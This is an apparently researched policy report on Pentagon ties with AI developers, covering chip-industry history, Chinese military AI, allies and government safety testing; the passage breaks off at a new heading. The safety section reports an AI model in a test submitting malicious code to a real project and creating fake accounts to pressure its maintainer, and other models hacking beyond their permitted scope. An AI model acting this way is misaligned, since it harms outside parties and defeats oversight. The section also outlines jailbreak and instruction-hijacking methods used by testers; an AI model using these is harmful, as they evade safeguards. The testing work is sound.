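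Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959. Early chips were too expensive for almost any civilian product, but the US Air Force needed a small, light guidance computer for its Minuteman II missile and was willing to pay. NASA bought chips for the Apollo spacecraft for similar reasons. In *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), the economist John Tilton recorded how production, prices and the military's share of the market changed. The last column is calculated from his figures.

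| Year | US production | Average price | Military share | Sales to other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% | None |
| 1963 | $16 million | $31.60 | 94% | $1 million |
| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85% | $6 million |
| 1965 | $79 million | $8.33 | 72% | $22 million |
| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53% | $70 million |
| 1967 | $228 million | $3.32 | 43% | $130 million |
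| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% | $197 million |

Manufacturers learned to waste fewer chips as they made more of them, so military orders helped cut the price by 95 per cent in six years. Cheaper chips attracted civilian buyers. Military purchases kept growing, from $4 million to about $115 million, but their share of total sales fell because other sales grew much faster. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller wrote that the Minuteman programme alone accounted for a fifth of all integrated circuits sold in 1965.

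The military helped the early chip industry mainly by buying chips when hardly anyone else would. It paid for little of the research, at least at Fairchild, where co-founder Robert Noyce estimated that the Pentagon never provided more than 4 per cent of the research budget. Noyce also cut prices sharply to win civilian customers, so even in this case, some of the rapid progress came from a company that did not want to depend on the Pentagon.

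Unlike chips, frontier AI developed with civilian demand first. Bowne (2023) observed in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* that commercial companies have funded most of AI's progress, and for civilian uses. By September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 a year. The military accounted for 37 per cent of the chip market in 1968. To account for the same share of revenue at a developer of Anthropic's size, the Pentagon would have to spend $25 billion a year with that developer, more than twice its total AI spending by Scharre's estimate.

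Selling models to the military also does less to improve the next product than selling chips did. Chip manufacturers learned something from each batch about making the next one, whereas an AI developer learns little from prompts it is not allowed to see.

The chip case may be a better guide to products with few civilian buyers. A company might struggle to sell civilians software that coordinates a thousand drones, or a model that runs on a small computer without an internet connection while an enemy jams its radio. If the Pentagon bought such products early and in large numbers, it could make them cheaper and more reliable years sooner. Defence demand might therefore speed up the development of some dangerous abilities without much effect on general models.

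### Indirect routes

Critics can accept that the contracts are small and still argue that they bring large benefits. Of these benefits, data has the most support from the Chinese studies. The Pentagon's military test datasets could help even if nobody trains on them, because they would show developers where their models fail. The contracts that The Intercept obtained describe the aim as "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Military testing improves the frontier model if the developer fixes a weakness in the model it sells to everyone, but not if it fixes only a separate military version. The public record does not show which has happened.

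Security clearances mainly help the companies that already have them. Anthropic waited 18 months for its own, so a new competitor could wait more than a year before starting any classified work. This delay protects existing suppliers from competition, but it does not obviously make them train models faster.

A small first contract can lead to a much larger one. Under US law, a company that successfully completes a prototype may receive a production contract without competing again, if the Pentagon chose it competitively for the prototype. This gives developers a reason to value a $2 million commitment for the larger contract it could lead to. For example, a 10 per cent chance of a contract worth $2 billion a year would be worth $200 million a year on average. But by the calculation in the previous table, even $200 million a year would save a developer of Anthropic's size less than five days.

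Help with energy and land could save far more time. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to look for sites on military bases that companies could lease for data centres. If such a site gave a developer 20 per cent more computing power, it would bring the developer's plans forward by about three months, again assuming that computing power doubles every year. However, the order provides for competitive leases and does not require companies to sell to the military to get one. A government that wanted American data centres for economic reasons might offer the same help. Anthropic has also signed very large computing deals without being on good terms with the Pentagon, which suggests that a developer can find sites and power elsewhere.

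Defence ties might speed up AI development most by giving developers political protection from regulation. A law requiring three months of outside testing before every release would delay a developer much more than any current contract could speed it up. If defence ties helped defeat such a law, they would affect the pace of AI far more than one would expect from the size of the contracts. Nobody has yet documented such a case.

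There is better evidence that a developer's relations with the Pentagon affect its civilian sales. According to The Standard, Anthropic's chief commercial officer told the court that one partner had replaced Claude in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue. The dispute also disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. These losses came from the government's punishment of Anthropic, so they do not show that ordinary suppliers gain civilian customers. But they give developers a much stronger reason to stay on good terms with the Pentagon than the value of its contracts does.

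### Training new models and adopting existing ones

Much of the disagreement arises because "speeding up AI" can mean either that developers train more capable models sooner or that armies adopt existing models sooner. The Pentagon can speed up adoption without affecting frontier training, because it can connect a model to a classified network after the developer has trained it for office workers and programmers.

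Defence demand has sped up the adoption of AI, as the rapid growth of GenAI.mil shows. Scharre thinks the United States and China are in an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race in spending. He thinks working out how to use a new technology usually matters more to an army than getting it first, as with tanks and aeroplanes.

*The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) identifies money as the main obstacle to military adoption of AI. Commands usually buy AI software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and the war with Iran has drained those accounts. In June 2026 the White House asked Congress for an extra $87.6 billion, including $67.1 billion for defence but nothing specifically for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey works for a company that sells planning software to the military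 and discloses that it would benefit from such funding, but his description of the request is still useful evidence that the Pentagon's money for AI is limited.

Contract rules are another obstacle. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its purchasing procedures. They preferred contracts they could negotiate quickly and change as the work progressed. Prototype agreements fit this preference better than traditional contracts, so they probably speed up adoption. They may also affect training, depending on how much a developer changes its plans for the customer.

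Developers also have reasons to hurry that don't require a military customer. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Rijo reported that the company believed it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

Faster adoption could still speed up training indirectly if it led rival states to fund their own developers and American companies then hurried to stay ahead. Contract figures cannot rule this out.

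### What would settle the question

Developers could best help settle this question by publishing their defence revenue separately, along with the cost of earning it. Contract ceilings are less useful because the Pentagon may never spend the full amount, and sales through partners such as Palantir may not appear under the developer's name. At present, if defence made up less than 1 per cent of revenue, it would be very unlikely to speed up AI development directly. A share above 10 per cent, or a large advance payment for a particular model, would make that a serious possibility.

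A developer's internal plans would be better evidence than its revenue, because they could show whether it enlarged a training run, moved a release date or reassigned researchers to satisfy a military customer. An auditor could also compare the computing power used to train general models with that used to adapt them for defence. If nearly all of the military work started after general training had finished, the Pentagon would be affecting the adoption of AI rather than the development of the most advanced models.

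Researchers could use Anthropic's exclusion from defence work to study whether such work speeds up development. They could measure how often Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released new models before and after March 2026, and how much each model improved on tests that none of the companies controls. If Anthropic slowed down relative to the others, losing defence work might be one reason. The comparison would be of little use until several more model generations had been released, because many of the 2026 models were already in development when the dispute began, and a chip shortage or a failed training run could easily have a larger effect than a lost contract.

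Researchers would need different records to test the indirect routes. Permit dates would show whether defence suppliers get power and land sooner than other companies with similar projects. Drafts of AI laws, read alongside lobbying records and lawmakers' correspondence, might show whether a supplier's military role won it an exemption. The most useful evidence of the effect on rivals would be foreign budget decisions that officials justified by citing the Pentagon's use of a particular model.

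## How other states respond

The agreements the Pentagon signed with frontier developers in the summer of 2025 may have sped up China's military AI programmes, made Chinese leaders more cautious about using force, or both. They did not start those programmes, since China was buying AI for its armed forces well before then.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of linking civilian technology with military needs. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to help the civilian economy by producing civilian goods as well. President Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of his defence plans. Xi also wants civilian companies and universities to strengthen the People's Liberation Army (PLA), partly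 by competing with state-owned firms for its contracts.

McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied 2,857 AI-related contract awards that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The contracts covered products ranging from language models to drones and logistics software. Of the top 15 contractors, 11 were state-owned companies or military research institutes. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, almost three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership.

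Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 awards with a published price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The number of awards rose from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, so the PLA was already buying AI from commercial firms before the July 2025 agreements. These figures leave out secret purchases, so they are not enough to tell whether China spends more or less than the United States.

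### DeepSeek in the Chinese armed forces

Anyone can download the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The PLA can therefore run them on its own computers without the company's agreement, and most of the contracts go to other firms that build tools around the models. McFaul and Bresnick describe several of the PLA's requests to suppliers in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The table lists three of these requests alongside American events.

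| Date | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | China | Hu Jintao introduces military-civil fusion |
| 2017 | United States | The Pentagon launches Project Maven |
| November 2024 | United States | Meta opens its Llama models to defence agencies |
| March 2025 | United States | The Pentagon starts using Claude Gov |
| March 2025 | China | A unit in Anhui asks for a network for practising cyberattacks that works with DeepSeek |
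| May 2025 | China | A PLA laboratory asks for 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research using DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen |
| June–July 2025 | United States | The Pentagon signs its four prototype agreements |
| August 2025 | China | A unit asks for a DeepSeek system to translate text, analyse flight paths and compare images |

The PLA made the first two requests before the July agreements, so those agreements cannot have caused them. A better explanation is that DeepSeek released a much stronger model in January 2025, which gave the PLA a model worth requesting. Older American programmes may still have influenced China. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged in June 2025 that the PLA had very likely already adapted language models, both Chinese and foreign, for intelligence work.

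Interest in DeepSeek continued after July. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months for tools based on its models. That is a tiny share of the roughly 25,000 notices that the PLA's procurement platform posts every day. Reuters separately reviewed tenders from 2025 and found a dozen that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

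A request does not prove that the PLA has a working system. The Jerusalem Post noted that Reuters could not establish whether suppliers had built all the products in the records it reviewed. Some Chinese military researchers doubt that DeepSeek is ready. Cheung and Lau cite experts at an army academy who warned that one of its models sometimes gives unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluators at defence research institutes complained that tests had used too few samples. Chinese officers therefore face some of the same reliability problems as American officers.

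By late 2026 the PLA was looking at more suppliers. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises a report by two US House committees, which says the PLA has explored using DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on isolated networks to write software and run AI agents. People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit also visited the headquarters of the developer Zhipu several times, most recently in August. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed. The committees' chairmen want tighter limits on Chinese AI in the United States, so they have a reason to stress the military connection, but their account fits the earlier procurement studies.

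### What Chinese officials and officers have said

There is no known official Chinese statement about the July 2025 agreements, and none of the PLA requests that these studies describe cites the agreements as a reason. The closest thing to a response that autumn was an opinion article in China Daily, *The rise of the US 'digital-military-industrial complex'* by Shi (2025), a lecturer at a provincial Communist Party school. Shi warned that a "Silicon Valley-Pentagon axis" might intensify arms races and make wars easier to start. The newspaper noted that these views were not necessarily its own.

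In March 2026, a reporter asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about talks between the Pentagon and AI companies on using AI to find weaknesses in China's power grids. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that the US government asks technology companies to serve its military targets directly, and that China would protect its networks "with all measures necessary" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

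Eight days later, another reporter asked about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI. Jiang Bin replied that giving algorithms power over life and death could lead to a loss of control like that in *The Terminator* (China's Ministry of National Defense, *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*). He said that China wants all relevant weapons to remain under human control and opposes using a lead in AI to "pursue absolute military dominance".

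These two statements are the most direct official reactions on record. They show that Chinese officials noticed the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies and wanted to be seen objecting. Neither announced a new programme, a larger budget or a change in military policy. In September 2026 Victor Gao, of the Chinese think tank Centre for China and Globalisation, was blunter, though he was not speaking for the government. *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) quotes him as saying, "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance."

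Chinese military writers have paid more attention to the war with Iran than to American contracts. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reports that in April 2026 PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, urged the PLA to integrate AI faster and cited the use of AI in that war. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) reports that theorists at China's National University of Defense Technology studied the Maven Smart System's use in the war. They wrote about using AI to combine intelligence, rank targets, plan routes and attack autonomously.

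This is the best evidence that American military AI encourages China to speed up its own. It is weaker evidence about supplier ties, although the two are hard to separate because Maven depends on commercial models. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) recounts a Pentagon official's statement that American forces had used Maven against 13,000 targets in 38 days. An officer who reads that figure may want a similar system without caring who supplied the model. Researchers at the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering had also described a similar design before the war.

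The war also gave Chinese observers reasons to doubt American strength. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, argued that the war exposed three major American limitations. In early April Wikistrat (2026), a consultancy, surveyed ten specialists on China and its armed forces. Almost all thought the war had not made a Chinese move on Taiwan more likely, but they also thought those forces were learning from it quickly. Both effects could be real at once, since a government can put off a war because its enemy looks strong and spend the extra time arming itself.

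### How China read the Anthropic dispute

Many Chinese commentators enjoyed Anthropic's troubles, because the company had pressed for limits on chip sales to China and cut off Chinese-controlled firms. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) reports that several also argued that companies can choose whether to work for the military but cannot dictate how it uses their technology. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* quotes a Chinese business publication predicting that "idealists like Anthropic" would be crushed.

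American officials have long made a similar complaint about China, where the law can compel companies to help the intelligence services. ChinaTalk also quotes a Taiwanese internet user who asked whether DeepSeek's founder would dare to tell the PLA what it could use his models for. If Chinese leaders believe that American developers are equally unable to refuse their government, they will assume that the Pentagon can have whatever those developers build, and a developer's own limits on how its models are used would do little to reassure them.

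### The Llama case

In at least one case, Chinese military use of a model came before its developer's tie with the US government and may have helped to cause it. According to the newsletter Nonzero, reports appeared in early November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military were using Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download. Within days, Meta said that US defence and security agencies could use Llama too, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Llama's terms of use had banned military applications, but Meta later said it had not meant the ban to apply to the American military.

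Nonzero argues that Meta was protecting its business. Some critics wanted the government to stop companies from releasing their most powerful models openly, and they could cite the Chinese research as a good example. By offering Llama to the Pentagon, Meta could present open models as an American military asset. The timing fits this explanation, but Anthropic, which faced no similar embarrassment, announced its partnership with Palantir three days after Meta's announcement, so Meta might have made the offer a few months later even without the Chinese research.

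Meta's decision did not stop the Chinese researchers, because a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Keeping a model closed does not fully prevent such use either. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that Chinese researchers had also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An American lead in commercial AI can therefore strengthen the rival it is supposed to deter. This is mainly a problem with selling AI to the public, because the Pentagon's versions on classified networks are much harder to copy.

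### What allies have chosen

America's allies have to decide how much to depend on American suppliers, and several chose to rely on them in 2025. NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System in March. In September the British Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir, which promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in the United Kingdom.

France put more weight on national control. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the Paris developer Mistral, whose models would run on infrastructure that France controls. Mistral had agreed in February 2025 to develop defence AI with Helsing, a German maker of military software and drones.

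All of these agreements came before the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, so they cannot show whether the dispute pushed governments towards their own suppliers. France already wanted to rely on its own suppliers, but the dispute gave other governments a new reason to do so. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* argued that a country that hopes to lead the world in AI needs others to trust that its companies are free from government influence. A tender issued since March 2026 that excluded American models and cited the dispute would be good evidence that a government had lost that trust.

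An ally with its own AI supplier avoids two risks: that an American company will refuse to support one of the ally's operations, and that Washington will order the company to cut the ally off. The June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models made the second risk easier to imagine. But a national model may be less capable, and allies that use different systems may find it harder to fight together. *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 report from CSET, found that the main obstacles to using AI decision-support systems in allied coalitions are political or bureaucratic.

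Taiwan has the most to lose if American deterrence fails, and analysts there disagreed about the dispute. ChinaTalk quotes Pei-Shiue Hsieh, of a Taiwanese defence research institute, who compared limits set by AI suppliers to the treaty that once barred the United States from building medium-range missiles. China never joined the treaty and gained an advantage in those weapons. Hsieh feared that if Anthropic's refusal spread through Silicon Valley, China would gain a similar lead in autonomous weapons. Another Taiwanese writer worried that local start-ups hoping for American government contracts now have to consider what they could lose by keeping to their own ethical limits.

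Hsieh's comparison is a good argument against every American developer refusing at once. It applies less to a single refusal, since the Pentagon quickly found other suppliers.

### How a state could signal restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The United States does not have to remove all doubt. A rival might be unsure whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use that advantage to destroy other states.

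An example with invented numbers shows how this uncertainty can keep a rival from attacking. If a war now would do the rival 20 units of harm, and being overpowered later would do it 100, attacking now is the better choice only if the rival thinks its chance of being overpowered is above 20 per cent. If it gives the three uncertain steps probabilities of 50, 50 and 60 per cent, that chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 15 per cent, and it waits. If closer military ties with developers led it to raise the probability of the third step to 90 per cent, the chance would rise to 22.5 per cent, and it would attack.

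To bring that figure down, the United States would have to do something that an aggressive government would be unwilling to copy, such as leaving a deposit with a third party that it forfeits if it attacks. Suppose that dominating the rival is worth 50 to an aggressive American government. If it has deposited 60, domination leaves it 10 worse off. Spending 60 on a peaceful gesture is not enough, because the government cannot get that money back whether or not it attacks, so domination still gains it 50.

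Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the deposit. The United States could keep many of them in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If the United States attacked, the host country could seize or destroy them. But a government with very powerful AI might take the chips back by force, or gain so much from attacking that it would not mind losing them. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today.

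They also propose milder steps. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The government could restrict access to models without that rule, tell more members of Congress about secret AI weapons, and give Congress more say over a first strike. Each step would be weak by itself, but together they would make a broken promise more visible and more politically damaging at home.

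Current American contracts make several of these steps less credible. A rival can test the public version of Claude or ChatGPT, but it learns little about a model on a classified network, because the developer may have made that model refuse fewer requests. An "all lawful uses" clause also leaves the limits to the government whose promise is in doubt. Anthropic's public refusal might have reassured a rival that American companies can check the military, but Anthropic was then punished and other companies signed quickly, which probably had the opposite effect.

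Close ties could make other signals more believable, because a government with no influence over developers cannot make credible promises about their models. As a major customer, the Pentagon could write a rule about sovereignty into its contracts, pay for research on making models follow it and let inspectors check the results. Ties therefore reassure other states most when they include limits that outsiders can check, and the agreements so far contain almost none.

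Rivals can also misread a signal. Patell and Guest warn that updating the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as President Trump has ordered, might lead other countries to conclude that the United States had discovered a new military capability and to rush to match it. China's promise of human control has the same weakness as an American one. China gave up nothing by making it, and the PLA has asked for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

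### Telling deterrence from provocation

To judge whether American AI deters or provokes China, researchers need evidence about the timing of China's decisions and the motives behind them. Peace in the Taiwan Strait would not prove deterrence, because Chinese leaders might have held back for economic reasons or never planned to attack. Chinese spending on AI might also rise without provocation, since the PLA was already expanding its purchases.

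| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| PLA requests for language models jump after a Pentagon agreement, with no new Chinese model to explain it | Provocation |
| Requests rise after each new Chinese model, whatever the Pentagon does | Little effect either way |
| Chinese budget papers justify spending by citing American supplier agreements | Provocation |
| Chinese war plans rate an invasion of Taiwan as less likely to succeed because of American AI | Deterrence |
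| Chinese leaders consider attacking early because they expect American AI to overpower them | Dangerous provocation |

The budget papers and war plans are secret and may remain so for decades. Researchers can study the timing of requests now, using the notices the PLA publishes, although China could respond to that attention by publishing fewer.

Anthropic's exclusion from defence work provides another test of whether supplier ties affect how threatened China feels. If Chinese military writers came to see Anthropic's models as less threatening than OpenAI's after March 2026, that would be a sign that the ties matter. If the writers continued to treat both companies as extensions of the American state, that would suggest the ties matter less than what the models can do.

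## Whether government ties make AI systems safer

Through their ties with a developer, government officials can change a model before anyone uses it, either by finding flaws the developer missed or by asking for a version with fewer safeguards. Both have happened, but the officials who found flaws mostly worked for civilian agencies, while the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals.

### What government testers found

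The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for abilities and weaknesses that matter to national security. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government. Neither buys models for the military, and developers work with both voluntarily.

In July 2025, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a person's behalf. It found two, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. The testers then combined them with a hijacking attack, which plants new instructions in text that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer for that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one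 business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

UK AISI spent several months attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it access to unreleased safeguards, models with some guardrails removed and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing products, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining classifiers. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests. Their attempts also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they found one.

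Both agencies also tested Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a simple attack that added a note falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the material. Other attacks hid harmful requests in ciphers or split them into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched some of these flaws individually. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

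The companies describe particular flaws and what they did about them, which is good evidence that government testing can make models safer. It is weaker evidence of how much safer, because the companies chose which cases to publish and did not say how many flaws remain. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It described the resulting product improvements as "voluntary", so a developer may leave a flaw unfixed.

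Testing can also cause accidents. OpenAI disclosed that its models and another developer's sometimes went beyond the permitted scope of a routine cyber test that UK AISI began on 25 July 2026. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a July test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute was restricting internet access in its tests and adding live monitoring to block misbehaving agents. Testers learn more from a model without safeguards, but they then need better containment than the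 developer's ordinary customers.

### The nuclear classifier

Some safety work depends on secrets that only governments have. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. It then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. The agency kept the list's secrecy level low enough for Anthropic to use it, and the company turned it into a classifier.

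The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could share its real data with the other. Anthropic instead generated artificial prompts from the agency's examples, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier labelled them correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

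Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures reveal how unusual the test set was. The only errors were the 5.2 per cent of dangerous prompts that the classifier missed, and they made up 3.8 per cent of the whole test. If *h* is the share of prompts that were dangerous:

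0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* ≈ 0.73

Nearly three-quarters of the prompts were therefore dangerous, so a set of 300 would have included only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4 per cent of harmless prompts would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of those 80.

Small error rates matter because very few real conversations about nuclear topics are dangerous. If 100 out of 100,000 were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would catch about 95 dangerous conversations and flag 999 harmless ones. More than nine out of ten warnings would be false.

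Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East had led more people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. It seems useful as a first filter, provided something else checks its warnings.

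The classifier is probably the best example of a safety gain that a developer could not easily have achieved alone. It also shows how a dispute in one part of government can threaten safety work in another. After President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the NNSA told its teams to pause work involving Claude and sent the company stop-work orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The dispute did not concern keeping nuclear knowledge from Claude's users.

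### Safeguards on military models

Military versions of models have moved in the opposite direction. Claude Gov's monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic sees neither its risk scores nor the Pentagon's prompts. The court record also describes checks that partly replace these protections. Before a new version goes into use, the Pentagon and cloud providers give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these checks, and can only respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

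Handing this work to the customer does not necessarily make a model less safe. The Pentagon knows more than Anthropic about what a good intelligence summary looks like, and it has a strong interest in avoiding errors that could kill its own troops. But tests before deployment will miss some problems that appear only in use. Anthropic could examine what its nuclear classifier had flagged, which is how it discovered that the classifier was misclassifying Middle East news. If a similar problem appeared on Claude Gov, Anthropic would learn of it only if the Pentagon noticed and reported it. There is no public evidence of how often anyone at the Pentagon reads the risk scores.

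The disputed OpenAI papers describe a further step, models with "minimal refusal rates". Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that it is in the final contract. The government's lawyer withdrew confirmation of the text and days later told The Intercept that it was not the final version. The lawyer said the correct document would follow, but gave no date.

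Her reading is plausible, but a low refusal rate could also mean that a model makes fewer mistakes. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to rank targets for drone strikes, which is sensible for a public product but doesn't help an air force. Suppose a military model receives 10,000 requests, of which 10 are illegal, and refuses 300, including all 10. If its developer cuts refusals to 10, the refusal rate will be 0.1% whether the model refuses exactly the illegal requests, which would be a great improvement, or refuses 10 harmless requests and obeys every illegal one.

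A contract meant to achieve the first result would set two targets: a low refusal rate for lawful requests and a high one for unlawful requests. The disputed text covers only refusals in general. If the Pentagon proposed that wording, as OpenAI says, the officials who drafted it either overlooked the difference or did not want the model to judge what is lawful. The final contract may handle this better.

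Models with few refusals also have legitimate uses in safety work. Developers frequently provide CAISI with versions that have reduced or no safeguards so that its testers can measure what the models can do. The danger comes from using such a model for real operations when no one independent monitors its use.

### AI in the Iran war

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that the Maven Smart System helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

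Claude was part of this system. Abiri cites reports from several news organisations that it was the main AI tool of Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East. Within Maven, it helped with intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. Much of this comes from unnamed sources, but Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, confirmed in March that his company was still using Claude. "Target identification" could mean that Claude summarised reports about buildings that analysts had already chosen as targets, or that it proposed the targets itself.

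One strike on the first day of the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Amodei, who did not know whether Claude had played a part, has said that a human makes the final decision.

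These statements may all be true, because an AI system can contribute to a wrongful strike without malfunctioning. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Cause | Example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | The records still list a school as a barracks | The age of the records and images in the system |
| Model error | The records show a school, but the model reports a barracks | The model's inputs and outputs for that target |
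| Human over-reliance | An officer approves the target without checking recent images | Time spent on each review, and what the officer opened |

The reported explanations for Minab combine the first and third causes. None of them is strictly a model error, although nobody outside the government can rule one out without the system's logs. If the explanations are right, a more accurate language model might not have saved the children, but a system that warned officers about old records might have, if they had heeded the warning.

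The campaign's speed alone does not prove that officers relied too much on AI. If each of 1,000 targets received ten minutes of human attention, the reviews would take 167 hours, which seven people working around the clock could complete in a day. Whether officers relied too much on AI depends on how many reviewers there were and how carefully they worked. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 targets are based on outdated records. With the same model and data, reviewers who catch 90 per cent of such mistakes would let one through, while rushed reviewers who catch half would let five through.

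AI can also make decisions more accurate and still increase the total number of mistakes. If it halves the error rate but lets an army strike four times as many targets, the army will make twice as many errors. A fair comparison would therefore need to consider how many strikes the army would have made without AI, as well as the error rates with and without it.

Anthropic's ties as a supplier could have helped here if its engineers had been able to investigate how officers used Claude and correct any weaknesses they found. Amodei's answer suggests that, as of June, the company had not learned enough to do that.

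### Developers as judges of their own risks

Khlaaf objects to the risk forecasts in the Pentagon's 2025 agreements for reasons beyond the companies' conflict of interest. In The Intercept, she pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests, and questioned whether such developers are fit to help build guardrails. She also called letting AI labs settle questions of life and death a "subversion of democratic processes."

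A New York Times report gives her argument some support. Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the newspaper found OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people inside the company had foreseen trouble, but executives with a business to run decided what to do about it. A forecast sent to the Pentagon would have reached someone outside the company, though that person might also have wanted the model quickly.

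Developers can reply that outside testers need their help. CAISI and UK AISI got many of their best results from internal documents, unprotected models and live classifier scores that only the companies could provide. The UK institute's own containment also failed in its July test, so independence does not guarantee competence. These points are a convincing argument for giving outside testers deep access, but they do not justify letting the developer make the final judgement. In the nuclear project, the developer built the classifier and a government agency checked the answers, which is much closer to what Khlaaf wants than a private forecast.

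An agency that checks a model can still have a conflict of interest if it is also a customer. The NNSA had good reason to want the nuclear classifier to work, but a Pentagon office under orders to deploy new models within 30 days has less incentive to report that one is unsafe. An inspector general or an agency that does not use the model would be a better judge.

### Voluntary promises and binding rules

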